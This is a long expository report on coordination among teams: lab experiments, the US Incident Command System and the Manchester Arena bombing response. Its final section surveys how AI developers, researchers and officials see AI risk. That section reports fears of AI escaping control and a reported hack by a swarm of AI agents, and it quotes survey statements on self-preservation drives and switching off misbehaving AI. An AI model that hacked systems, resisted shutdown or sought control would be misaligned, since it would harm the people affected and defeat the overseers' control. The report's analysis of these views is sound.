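Most of the teams described so far worked for one organization on one job. A serious road accident brings together teams that may never have met. Firefighters cut the driver out of the car, paramedics keep the driver alive on the way to hospital, and surgeons repair the injuries. Each team has its own goal and training, and often its own employer, but all of them want the driver to survive.

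When several organizations must act together, they form what psychologists call a multiteam system, meaning two or more teams that pursue their own goals but depend on one another for at least one common goal. John Mathieu, Michelle Marks and Stephen Zaccaro introduced the idea in 2001. Keiser (2021) writes in *Multiteam Systems in the U.S. Army* that they were responding to incidents that poor coordination had caused in military training exercises.

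A multiteam system differs from a large team in that its members depend more on their own teammates than on people in the other teams, and one team can reach its goal while the system fails. Firefighters may open a crashed car without a mistake but take so long that the driver dies. In *Teams Won't Solve This Problem*, DeChurch and Zaccaro argue that research on single teams doesn't cover such cases, because the teams' goals partly conflict and each person belongs to both a team and the wider system.

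### How closely the teams' work is linked

Teams in a system can depend on one another to different degrees. At a car crash, police directing traffic and firefighters mopping up fuel don't have to wait for each other, but surgeons can't start until the paramedics deliver the patient. Teams depend on one another most when they must act at the same moment, as when firefighters cut through the car's roof while a paramedic inside holds the driver's neck still.

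*Teamwork in Multiteam Systems* (Marks, DeChurch and colleagues, 2005) tested whether teamwork between teams matters more when the teams depend more on each other. The researchers assigned 184 students to 46 systems, each with two pairs flying simulated fighter aircraft. One pair attacked enemy aircraft and the other attacked ground defences, and together they protected six computer-flown allied aircraft. Each system flew three missions. In one, the researchers placed the enemy aircraft and ground defences close together, so the pairs had to fight at the same time and protect each other. In the other two, the pairs could work separately or take turns.

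Observers rated how well the students worked together within each pair and between the two pairs. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the system's score.

| What the researchers rated | Loosely linked missions | Closely linked mission |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork between the pairs | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Teamwork within the air pair | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Teamwork within the ground pair | 0.51 | 0.36 |
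| Joint planning beforehand | 0.27 | 0.15 |

After the researchers accounted for how well each pair worked internally, teamwork between the pairs predicted the score only in the closely linked mission. In the loosely linked missions, a system did well if each pair did its own job well. Organizations that seldom need to act at the same moment may therefore gain little from improving their teamwork with each other.

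The four students in each group had 20 minutes to plan together before each mission. Marks and colleagues expected good planning to help most when the pairs depended closely on each other, but it helped only in the loosely linked missions. They suggest that some groups planned for each pair's goals instead of the common one, that others made detailed joint plans too rigid for a hard mission, and that pairs in constant contact had to make new plans during the mission anyway.

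That result is discouraging for organizations that hope to prepare for a crisis by planning together. But the researchers interviewed only the pilot of the air pair about the plan, so a system could score well on planning because that one student understood the plan, even if the other pair did not.

### Training leaders to look between the teams

One possible remedy for gaps between teams is to put someone in charge of them. DeChurch and Marks (2006), in *Leadership in Multiteam Systems*, added a pair of leaders to a similar simulation. They ran 64 systems of six students, each with a leadership pair, an air pair and a ground pair. The system had to clear four enemy bases, and a base counted only if the air pair destroyed all the aircraft there and the ground pair destroyed all the ground targets. If the air pair finished its work at two bases and the ground pair finished at the other two,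 the system would score zero even though each pair had done half its job.

The researchers chose at random which leaders received each of two kinds of training. Strategy training taught leaders to plan how the pairs' actions should fit together, such as having the ground pair fly below enemy radar until the air pair had cleared the sky. Coordination training taught them to watch both pairs during the mission and tell each what the other was doing. Leaders who did not receive a given kind of training learned the same basic tasks without the emphasis on the links between the pairs.

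Strategy training raised observers' ratings of coordination between the pairs from about 2.5 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Coordination training had no clear effect on those ratings, but it made the pairs attack in the right order more often. Neither kind of training changed how well the two students within a pair worked together, so the benefit was limited to coordination between pairs.

DeChurch and Marks emphasize that systems with better coordination between pairs cleared more bases. But the training had no clear effect on the number of bases cleared. That number's correlation with strategy training was only 0.03, and with coordination training 0.22, and chance could explain even the larger correlation. A sample of 64 systems is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from either kind of training. As in earlier studies, ability may also explain part of the link between coordination and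 success.

*Mind the gap* (Murase, Carter and colleagues, 2014) re-examined the same 64 systems to test whether mental models explained the leaders' influence. Before the final mission, each student had ranked nine actions for several imagined situations. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 4 against the order that the simulation's designers considered best. The scores measured how accurately students understood how the teams should interact, rather than how well they knew the workings of their own team.

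Leaders with more accurate models explained clearer plans (standardized coefficient 0.25). Pairs whose leaders explained clearer plans had more accurate models (0.28), pairs with more accurate models coordinated better with each other (0.29), and systems whose pairs coordinated better cleared more bases (0.50).

Each link is plausible, but their product is only 0.01, so leaders who were one standard deviation more accurate would improve the system's performance by about a hundredth of a standard deviation through this route. Leaders can also help in other ways, such as by directing the pairs during the mission. The pairs' own earlier experience mattered more than the plan. They had flown two practice missions without the leaders, and their understanding at that point of how the teams interacted predicted their later accuracy more strongly (0.45) than the leaders' explanation did (0.28).

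### Why more contact can make things worse

However, a system can perform worse when ordinary members coordinate directly with people in other teams. *Coordinated Action in Multiteam Systems* (Davison, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2012) found this in a study of 233 larger systems, each with three specialized teams of six. Coordination by the system's leaders or by boundary spanners, the members who deal with other teams on their own team's behalf, did help, but only when it centred on the team whose work was most critical at the time.

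At the roadside, the firefighters' work is the most critical while the driver is trapped, so the others should fit their work around it. Once the driver is out, everyone should fit their work around the paramedics'. If a firefighter and a paramedic privately agree to bring the driver out through the door, while their officers have agreed to take off the roof, the rescue will go wrong even though each pair has coordinated.

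Size helps explain why this differs from the student experiments. With two teams of two, only four pairs of people from different teams can coordinate directly. With three teams of six, there are 108 such pairs, but the number falls to three if each team deals with the others through one person. The student experiments also rated how well the teams' actions fitted together, which is different from how much contact their members had.

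Dividing up the planning among teams causes similar problems. Lanaj, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems*, studied 210 systems of the same size. When teams did more of their own planning, they showed more initiative and aimed higher, which improved performance. But they also took excessive risks and failed to coordinate, and these harms outweighed the benefits. In the US National Research Council's *Multiteam Systems as the Context for Individuals and Teams* (2014), a committee advising the Army suggested that plans are more likely to clash when more people make them, and that people who share responsibility for a decision may be more willing to take risks.

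A central team may have the best view of how the teams' work fits together, but it shouldn't necessarily decide everything, because the teams know things about their own jobs that it doesn't. *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems* (Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) argues that hierarchy both helps and hinders such systems. The teams shouldn't necessarily hurry to agree, either. Research by Trevor Foulk, Klodiana Lanaj and John Hollenbeck, as described by the University of Maryland, contradicts the usual advice to settle strategy and goals quickly.

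Hollenbeck co-wrote all four of these studies, and much of this work used the same kind of exercise with US Air Force officers. The samples are far larger than in most research on teams, but the studies don't independently confirm one another. The officers were also used to a chain of command, so people from organizations with no common superior might react differently when told to leave coordination to others.

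### When teams define the problem differently

Even a good boundary spanner can pass on a message that the other team misunderstands. If a firefighter radios "It's stable", meaning that the car won't roll, a paramedic may think the driver is out of danger. In *Same Page, Different Books*, Firth, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) tested whether frame-of-reference training, which gives people a common standard for judgement, could prevent such misunderstandings in 249 systems.

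In this exercise, teams had to report how sure they were of a target's location. According to Keiser, the training consisted of a handout and a three-minute explanation of what each level of confidence should mean, and only the leadership team in each 14-person system received it. The training improved coordination between teams, which improved the system's performance. The effects were mostly small, but the training took little effort. Coordination improved more when the teams also worked well internally, perhaps because a team has to organize its own reports before a common standard can make them useful.

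A handout can define what "80 per cent sure" means, but a definition is less likely to settle a disagreement about what the teams are trying to do. The National Research Council gives the example of Task Force Phoenix, which brought together US and allied soldiers with the police and army of the country they were working in. Their common goal was to make local people safer. But police officers are trained to arrest "bad guys" and bring them to justice, while soldiers are trained to defeat them so that they can no longer fight. If armed men were hiding in a house, the police might want to surround it and wait, while the soldiers wanted to attack. Within each group, members would understand one another well, which could make it harder for them to notice that the other group had a different plan.

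### Loyalty to one's own team

Building a close team can also weaken its ties to other teams. Keiser notes that cohesion usually helps a team working alone but can lead to competition and conflict between teams in a system. Contact between groups may make this worse. The National Research Council's committee expected that a unit working closely with people it sees as very different, such as a foreign police force, would become more attached to its own members.

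Team loyalty may not always have this effect. The committee describes a study by DiRosa of US Army platoons, in which soldiers' attachment to their own squad rose with their attachment to the platoon's other squads when squad cohesion was very low or very high. At moderate levels of cohesion, the two were unrelated. But squads in one platoon have the same employer, uniform and commander, so loyalty to one squad may extend to the others more easily than loyalty to a fire service would extend to a hospital.

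An obvious remedy is to encourage people to identify with the whole system. Mell, DeChurch and colleagues tested what happens when only some teams do (*Identity Asymmetries*, 2020). They grouped 84 five-person teams into 21 systems that played a computer strategy game. They led some teams to identify mainly with their own team and others mainly with the system, then measured how much information the teams shared.

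System-focused teams shared information equally with everyone, but team-focused teams shared less with system-focused teams than with each other. Mell and colleagues argue that a team-focused team treats information as something to trade, so it has less reason to give any to a team that will help it regardless. In a second experiment, people who identified with their own team did take this more calculating view of other teams.

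Systems whose teams shared more information with one another also performed better on their joint work. A campaign to build a common identity could therefore disappoint if it wins over only two of four organizations, because those two will share freely while the others may give them less in return. Mell and colleagues used a computer model to explore other mixtures of teams, and the results suggested that performance doesn't rise steadily as more teams identify with the system.

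Even a common identity throughout the system may not be enough. Most earlier studies found that it helped teams work together, but Mell and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Porck and others that found the opposite. The experiments on identity also don't show whether similar mental models inside a team weaken its outside ties in the same way. They might, because people who rarely have to explain themselves to one another may forget that outsiders need an explanation, but this is a guess.

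### Does everyone need the same model?

Organizations probably don't need to train everyone, although nobody seems to have tested this directly. Keiser searched for training experiments on multiteam systems up to January 2020 and found only two, one by DeChurch and Marks and one by Firth and colleagues. Both trained only the leaders, and neither compared that with training everyone.

The results so far suggest that everyone needs to share a small part of the mental model, and only a few people need the rest. The study by Murase and colleagues supports the need for a shared part, because coordination was better when the pairs doing the work, and not just their leaders, knew the right order of actions. This need also fits the finding by Niler and colleagues that team cognition is somewhat more closely linked to performance in teams that depend heavily on outsiders. At a road accident, for example,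 every firefighter should know that nobody moves the car while a paramedic is inside, and whom to ask if that seems wrong, but only the officer in charge needs to know how long the driver can wait for surgery.

Giving everyone a broad understanding can distract teams from their specialized work. In 2016, De Vries, Hollenbeck and colleagues studied 236 systems, each with 14 people divided into several teams. Members with experience in several specialties helped teams coordinate with one another but could draw attention away from each team's own specialty. The systems could avoid this distraction and still coordinate better if a central team worked closely with the specialists.

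Boundary spanners have a harder job when no central team has authority over everyone. In the experiments, the leaders' role gave them the right to direct the teams. A representative of an independent organization may reach an agreement with the others and still have to persuade colleagues at home. Standard emergency structures solve part of this problem by settling in advance who coordinates. Murase and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the leaders first agree on how the teams should interact and then each explain it to their own team. People tend to accept such messages more readily from a member of their own group. But a leader who spends too much time with the other groups can start to look like an outsider and lose that advantage.

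Research since 2020 has not settled how well any of this works outside a simulation. Campbell, Torres and colleagues (2022) used historical accounts to study real multiteam systems that had failed. This avoids the artificiality of a game but, like accident reports, leaves out the successes. Leslie, McCoy and Zaccaro (2025), in *Leading Multiteam Systems in Polycrisis Conditions*, use the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax as an example of skilled teams failing to coordinate. Attackers stole the personal details of more than 140 million people through a software flaw that the company had been warned about but had not fixed everywhere. Warnings need to reach the people who can act on them, so an organization that relies on boundary spanners needs more than one for each important link, in case the usual person is away.

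## Can an imposed command structure replace shared understanding?

Organizations that will need one another in an emergency rarely have time to learn one another's jobs. It takes less time to give them all the same command structure, so that people who have never met know who is in charge, whom they report to and what each term means. The United States uses the Incident Command System, which can organize thousands of strangers but seems to work best among people who already have similar training and experience. Britain's looser rules for working together failed badly after a bombing in Manchester in 2017.

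### From California wildfires to a national rule

According to Wildfire Today (2019), 773 wildfires burned in Southern California during 13 days in 1970, killing 16 people and destroying 722 homes. Fire services helped one another, but they had no standard way of running a joint operation. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists problems from that period, including agencies that were organized differently and supervisors with too many people reporting to them.

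Congress then paid Forest Service researchers to design a system that would greatly improve how the region's agencies coordinated, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. FIRESCOPE was the partnership of federal, state and local fire services that came out of this effort. Its system spread through California and attracted national attention in the 1980s.

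After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 9/11 Commission recommended giving federal security money only to places that adopted the system (Urgent Communications' *Don't wait for Armageddon*). President George W. Bush ordered a national system in 2003, and the government built it around the Californian one. State and local agencies have since had to adopt the national system to qualify for federal preparedness grants.

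### How the system works

The Incident Command System divides the management of an emergency into five functions. Command sets the objectives and takes overall responsibility. Operations directs the work on the ground, planning tracks the situation and the available crews, logistics obtains supplies, and finance records the costs. Vendrell explains that one person can perform all five in a small incident.

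Each supervisor should direct between three and seven people, a range called the span of control. Everyone uses the same terms. A "tanker" is an aircraft that drops water or retardant, and a "tender" is a truck that carries water. Firefighters in some parts of the country call the truck a tanker, so without common terms, a commander who wanted one might get the other. In a large incident, managers also write a plan for each working period, often 12 or 24 hours, that lists the objectives, assignments and radio channels.

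When several agencies have legal authority over the same incident, they form a unified command. Each agency provides a commander, and the commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan. A single operations chief then carries out the plan using crews from all the agencies. Each agency keeps its legal powers, so the arrangement depends on the commanders agreeing.

Suppose a grass fire starts beside a road and one fire engine arrives. Its captain is the incident commander and performs all five functions. When the wind rises and four more engines come, the captain briefs a more senior officer, who takes command. By the time 20 crews are at work, that officer cannot direct them all, so she appoints an operations chief, who divides the fire's edge into four sections and puts a supervisor in charge of the five crews in each. Other officers take over planning and logistics.

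The fire then spreads into a national forest and threatens a town. The county fire service, the Forest Service and the sheriff form a unified command and write a plan for the next day. Under the plan, the sheriff's deputies will clear the east side of town by noon, and the fire crews will hold the main road until the deputies finish. A crew that arrives overnight from another state can learn from the plan who its supervisor is, which channel to use and why the road matters.

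That crew now knows who is responsible for what, which is much of what Cannon-Bowers and colleagues called the team interaction model. Its members have learned only a little about the task and almost nothing about their new teammates' strengths and weaknesses. They can manage without that knowledge mainly because they already know how to fight a wildfire.

### Using the structure flexibly

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, found that a fire department used the system flexibly despite its many rules. Commanders added and removed parts of the structure as an incident changed, and moved people between roles. Authority over a decision could pass informally to whoever knew most about the problem. For example, a junior officer who understood chemical spills might decide how to approach a leaking tank. If a plan failed, the commander could pull the crews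 back and start again with a different structure.

Firefighters could also improvise within limits, for example by using a tool in an unusual way or departing from a routine that no longer made sense. To do this safely, they had to know what others were doing. A crew that cuts a hole in a roof to let out heat, for instance, can draw the fire towards colleagues inside.

Bigley and Roberts found that the fire department worked hard to build this shared understanding during the incident. The first commander formed a picture of the fire and passed it on when handing over command. Supervisors kept a detailed picture of their own areas, while the commander kept a rougher picture of the whole. The command structure gave people set occasions to compare what they knew, but they still had to make the comparison themselves. The better-performing nuclear control room crews that Waller and colleagues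 observed also built a common understanding during the event.

The study covered only one department, whose members had trained together and knew the system well. It is good evidence that a formal structure need not prevent adaptation, but weak evidence that people new to the structure could adapt it in the same way.

### What the critics found

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters to which the federal government sent urban search and rescue teams, which look for people trapped in collapsed buildings. The Incident Command System worked best when the people using it belonged to an existing community of responders, the work was routine for them, and few new groups or ways of working appeared after the disaster.

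Search teams largely meet those conditions because they train to common standards, but the churches, companies and volunteers who turn up after a hurricane usually do not meet them. Buck and colleagues concluded that the attempt to organize all disaster management around the system "probably will not succeed as intended".

Even successful responses are hard to credit to the command structure alone. The 9/11 Commission thought the response to the attack on the Pentagon had mostly gone well and attributed this to the responders' strong working relationships and trust in one another, their use of the Incident Command System, and a regional approach to emergencies. Agencies that get on well may also be more willing to adopt a common system, so comparing places with and without one could exaggerate its benefit.

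Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, was a much harder test. The national version of the system was less than two years old, and some officials in Louisiana were still learning its basics after the storm hit. Federal, state and military commanders ran separate operations instead of a unified command. In New Orleans, crews in boats and helicopters rescued thousands of people from flooded houses but left many of them on highway overpasses, where nobody had arranged enough water or transport. A multiteam system can fail this way even when each team does its own job well.

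Donald Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (2007) points out that none of the official reviews of the Katrina response questioned whether the Incident Command System was the right approach. He argued in a 2009 paper that the system is a network with a hierarchy placed on top. The commander has limited power over people from other organizations, who may dispute his or her authority, so the hierarchy also depends on trust. Katrina involved far more organizations than a typical wildfire, and many had never worked together.

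But the hurricane also flooded most of a city and destroyed much of its communications, and any structure might have failed in those conditions. In a more encouraging case from Moynihan, a task force used the system to eradicate a poultry disease from California in 2002 and 2003, although many of the animal health staff were new to the system. The outbreak lasted for months, which gave them time to learn.

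The kind of problem matters too. Firefighters usually know how to fight a fire and need to agree on where and when. In an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease, much of the work is finding out what is happening, and the person who finds out may be a laboratory scientist far down the chain of command. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, published by the IBM Center for the Business of Government, describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, had to adapt incident command for such work.

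*Pathways of representation in network governance* (2022) examined who gets a say in ten of the most jurisdictionally complex US wildfires of 2017. Commanders had to act quickly on expert advice but also hear from the many parties affected. Unified command includes agencies with legal authority over the incident, but an electricity company whose lines cross the fire may have to pass on vital information through a liaison officer.

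All this evidence comes from case studies, none of which compares similar disasters with and without the system. The studies are better evidence of when the system works than of how much it helps.

### The Manchester Arena attack

Britain's rules for joint working followed a coroner's recommendations after the London bombings of 7 July 2005. The Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Programme (JESIP) began in 2012 as an effort to change how police, fire and ambulance services worked together (techUK's *Interoperability in Justice and Public Safety Forum*). Under JESIP, each service keeps its own commanders, and no single person commands all three.

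JESIP's *Joint Doctrine* (2024) sets out five principles. Commanders should meet in one place as soon as possible, communicate in plain language, and coordinate by agreeing on priorities and which organization leads. They should also assess the risks together and establish a common picture of the situation. To help them do this, it provides a standard format for the first report from the scene and a standard sequence for making decisions.

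On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena, as a concert ended. The emergency services had a joint doctrine, manuals and training courses, and had practised together. The table shows some of what happened next, drawn mostly from the Manchester Arena Inquiry's 2022 report on the emergency response.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:31 | The bomb explodes |
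| 22:53 | The first paramedic enters the City Room |
| 22:54 | The first fire engine from Manchester Central, a station near the arena, reaches a station about three miles away |
| 23:06 | Six ambulances leave Manchester Central fire station for the arena |
| 23:15 | Two more paramedics enter the City Room |
| 23:39 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room |
| 00:36 | The first fire engine reaches the scene |
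| 00:57 | Greater Manchester Police declare a major incident |
| 04:15 | The services' most senior commanders hold a joint meeting |

The fire and ambulance services had chosen different places to gather, and the ambulances waited at the station that the fire engine had left. Commanders did not meet at the scene, and the control rooms shared no working radio channel. The police duty officer declared Operation Plato, the plan for an armed terrorist on the move, but did not tell the other services. At 00:15, a fire officer at police headquarters learned of the declaration, while another fire officer asked the fire control room about it and was told there had been none.

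Much of the information that commanders needed was available. The police commander in the City Room, the armed officers and the only paramedic there all thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection. Nobody from the other services asked the police commander. As in Cooke and colleagues' example of a silent co-pilot, some team members knew something the team as a whole never used.

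Only three paramedics entered the room. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, tables and crowd barriers, although firefighters had suitable stretchers and training. Saunders concluded that one victim, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with a better response, and that there was a remote possibility of saving another, Saffie-Rose Roussos.

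Most members of the other services did not notice that the firefighters were missing. Saunders thought this suggested that they did not appreciate what a fire service could contribute. If so, they had no reason to wonder why the firefighters hadn't arrived.

The attack was not a fair test of what the principles can do when everyone has learned them because, according to the inquiry, many non-specialist responders knew little or nothing about the plans. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises 'unreservedly' for 'inadequate' response to Manchester Arena bombing* reports the finding that the police force had failed to embed JESIP adequately in its staff. The response is better evidence that an organization can adopt a doctrine and run courses on it without changing what its people do under pressure.

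Six months before the bombing, a review had warned that such an attack could overwhelm the duty officer (The Independent's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*). Similar problems had arisen in exercises, and the services had not always corrected them. Saunders at one point suggested abandoning JESIP, but the witnesses persuaded him that its principles were still the best way to get help to the injured. He called instead for more practice of the right kind.

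### What has changed since

JESIP (2023) reviewed its doctrine against the inquiry's recommendations and made only small amendments, leaving the principles almost unchanged. The 2024 edition calls for annual awareness training and, for anyone who manages incidents, a joint course at least every three years. It also tells control rooms to open a shared line as soon as someone declares a major incident involving several services.

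That last rule still relies on a prompt declaration that reaches everyone. If the line had depended on Greater Manchester Police's declaration in 2017, it would have opened more than an hour after the last living casualty left the City Room. The city's services have since adopted a more reliable arrangement. Professional Security reports that they now keep a shared radio channel open at all times and that a fire liaison officer works alongside the police duty officer, so no overloaded person has to remember to set up either measure.

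The inquiry also recommended that Greater Manchester's police, fire and ambulance services review one another's plans at least every six months, and that national bodies consider realistic training in the stress and pace of an attack that comes without warning. The Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* reports that responses to many major incidents have tested the service's reforms. This is encouraging, but it is the service's own assessment.

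JESIP began a broader review in June 2026. Its *Doctrine Review* (2026) asks responders which problems keep recurring and whether training has helped. JESIP plans to publish a new edition of the doctrine in May 2027, ten years after the attack.

### What a structure needs from the people in it

The American system might have helped in Manchester. Under it, crews check in on arrival, so a single operations chief with a list of them would have been more likely to notice that no firefighters had come. But a unified command also requires the commanders to meet, as the British rules already did.

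A command structure can settle in advance who reports to whom, what the terms mean and when the next plan is due, so people don't have to work these out during the emergency. But it cannot give a police officer knowledge of what firefighters can do, or an ambulance commander grounds to trust a police officer's judgement that a room is safe. It also can't make independent organizations accept the same level of risk. Saunders recommended that the Home Office and other national bodies consider how to give the three services a common attitude to risk. Without one, commanders with the same information may still disagree about whether rescuers should enter or wait.

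Joint exercises can teach people some of this and expose disagreements about risk while there is still time to argue about them. But exercises in Greater Manchester had already exposed some of the problems, and those problems still had to be fixed.

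## Do AI developers, safety researchers and officials see AI risk the same way?

The people who would handle an AI crisis disagree about the danger itself. Manchester's emergency services disagreed about how much risk rescuers should take, but they all understood the danger of a bomb. Some leading AI developers fear that AI systems could soon escape human control, an idea the US president has called a hoax. Views also vary widely within each group.

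A mental model of AI risk has to cover at least five questions: what the danger is, how soon it could arrive, what its early signs are, who should act, and which actions are safe.

### What people in each group have said

AI risk can mean misuse, an accident, humans losing control of AI, or a rival country getting ahead. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development because humans might lose control of AI. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and an attack two months earlier, in which a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, a competitor, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that such a swarm could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that slowing down would be worth the downsides. But Jensen Huang, who runs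 the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks people exaggerate the risks.

Researchers are just as divided. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their rough estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, put it at zero. Among safety researchers, Paul Christiano said about 50 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy said almost 100 per cent.

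People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what is safe. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a critic writing as CA23 argues that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A developer could see the pause as the safe step even though the critic thinks the race leading up to it is the danger. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the company looks good if its methods can solve the safety problem, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder. Anthropic has lost some of its former allies in the safety movement over this dispute, Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

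They also disagree about who should act. Altman wants governments to coordinate internationally. One of the goals in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for AI safety to become a universal practice "backstopped by law". President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Agreeing on the early signs may not help much if people interpret them differently. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, found significant disagreement about what to conclude from measurements of AI's ability to do AI research (METR, 2025). It began a pilot survey of 18 forecasters to find out where they differed most.

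### Tool or agent?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. Their answers tended to treat AI either as a controllable tool, which has no goals of its own and can be switched off, or as an uncontrollable agent, which will develop drives such as self-preservation. The table gives average agreement with some of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

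| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

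The groups disagreed much more about whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI than about whether it would try to preserve itself. People in industry were the least likely to say that safety work is a waste of time.

These averages come from very few people. Every published average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them, and the industry figures fit a group of 14. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

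Many experts probably hold some beliefs from each pattern, so the two patterns don't necessarily describe two separate camps. Field found that certain beliefs tend to go together, but the academics and industry staff averaged close to the middle of the scale on most statements, and individuals varied by more than a point around the overall average.

Many respondents did not know basic safety terms. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. "Scalable oversight" means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. For each term, around six in ten respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than other respondents about some standard machine learning concepts.

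Field suggests that some scepticism comes from this unfamiliarity. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think people overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5 per cent of the variation). Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, and none of the readings clearly changed opinions. A briefing that explains the safety researchers' case may therefore teach developers and officials the terms without changing many minds.

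### How soon?

Anthropic's researchers put largely the same questions to the company's staff and the American public in August 2026. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

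Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree. So the groups seem to agree on what AI progress would lead to and disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The staff may have learned something from working with AI every day that the public doesn't know, but their company's success also depends on rapid progress. Staff at other developers may think differently. When the researchers surveyed the public again in September, the figure of 39 per cent had risen to 44.

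Outside experts expect slower progress than Anthropic's staff do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an April and May 2026 survey of experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists) and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The typical expert was very unsure, giving a one in four chance that it would happen by 2039 and the same chance for after 2065.

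Experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings.

The company leaders may still be right. The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, so the forecast was probably too low.

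### How quickly an official position can move

None of these three surveys gives separate results for government officials. The nearest evidence comes from exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In these, the advice that officials and other experts gave depended on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Otherwise, we have to rely on officials' public statements, which can change quickly.

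*Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 13 September that Trump opposed a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. The next day, Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. Two weeks later, he announced an accord under which AI companies would police themselves through internal and external reviews (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

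On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Safety researchers are not on that list, though some work for such groups or companies. By 9 November, Trump was saying the risks could be managed and was open to guardrails (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

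Trump's priority of keeping America ahead in AI hardly changed. In September, he said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. The task force's purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). In the November interview, he said he did not want rules that would leave the country a distant second to China (凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国*, 2026). To predict what the White House would do in a crisis, a developer could probably rely more on that priority than on the White House's latest description of the danger.

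What officials say also doesn't reliably show what they will do. On the day of the hoax posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had earlier temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. The president doesn't speak for all officials, either. Salon's *"Hoax": Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) describes pressure for rules from both parties, and Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasts Trump's view with worry in Europe and China.

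Experts' opinions seem to change more slowly than officials'. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to predict AI's impact on a ten-level scale, and 74 per cent of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast. Joint planners may therefore need to check what officials think more often than what researchers think.

### Facts, values and words

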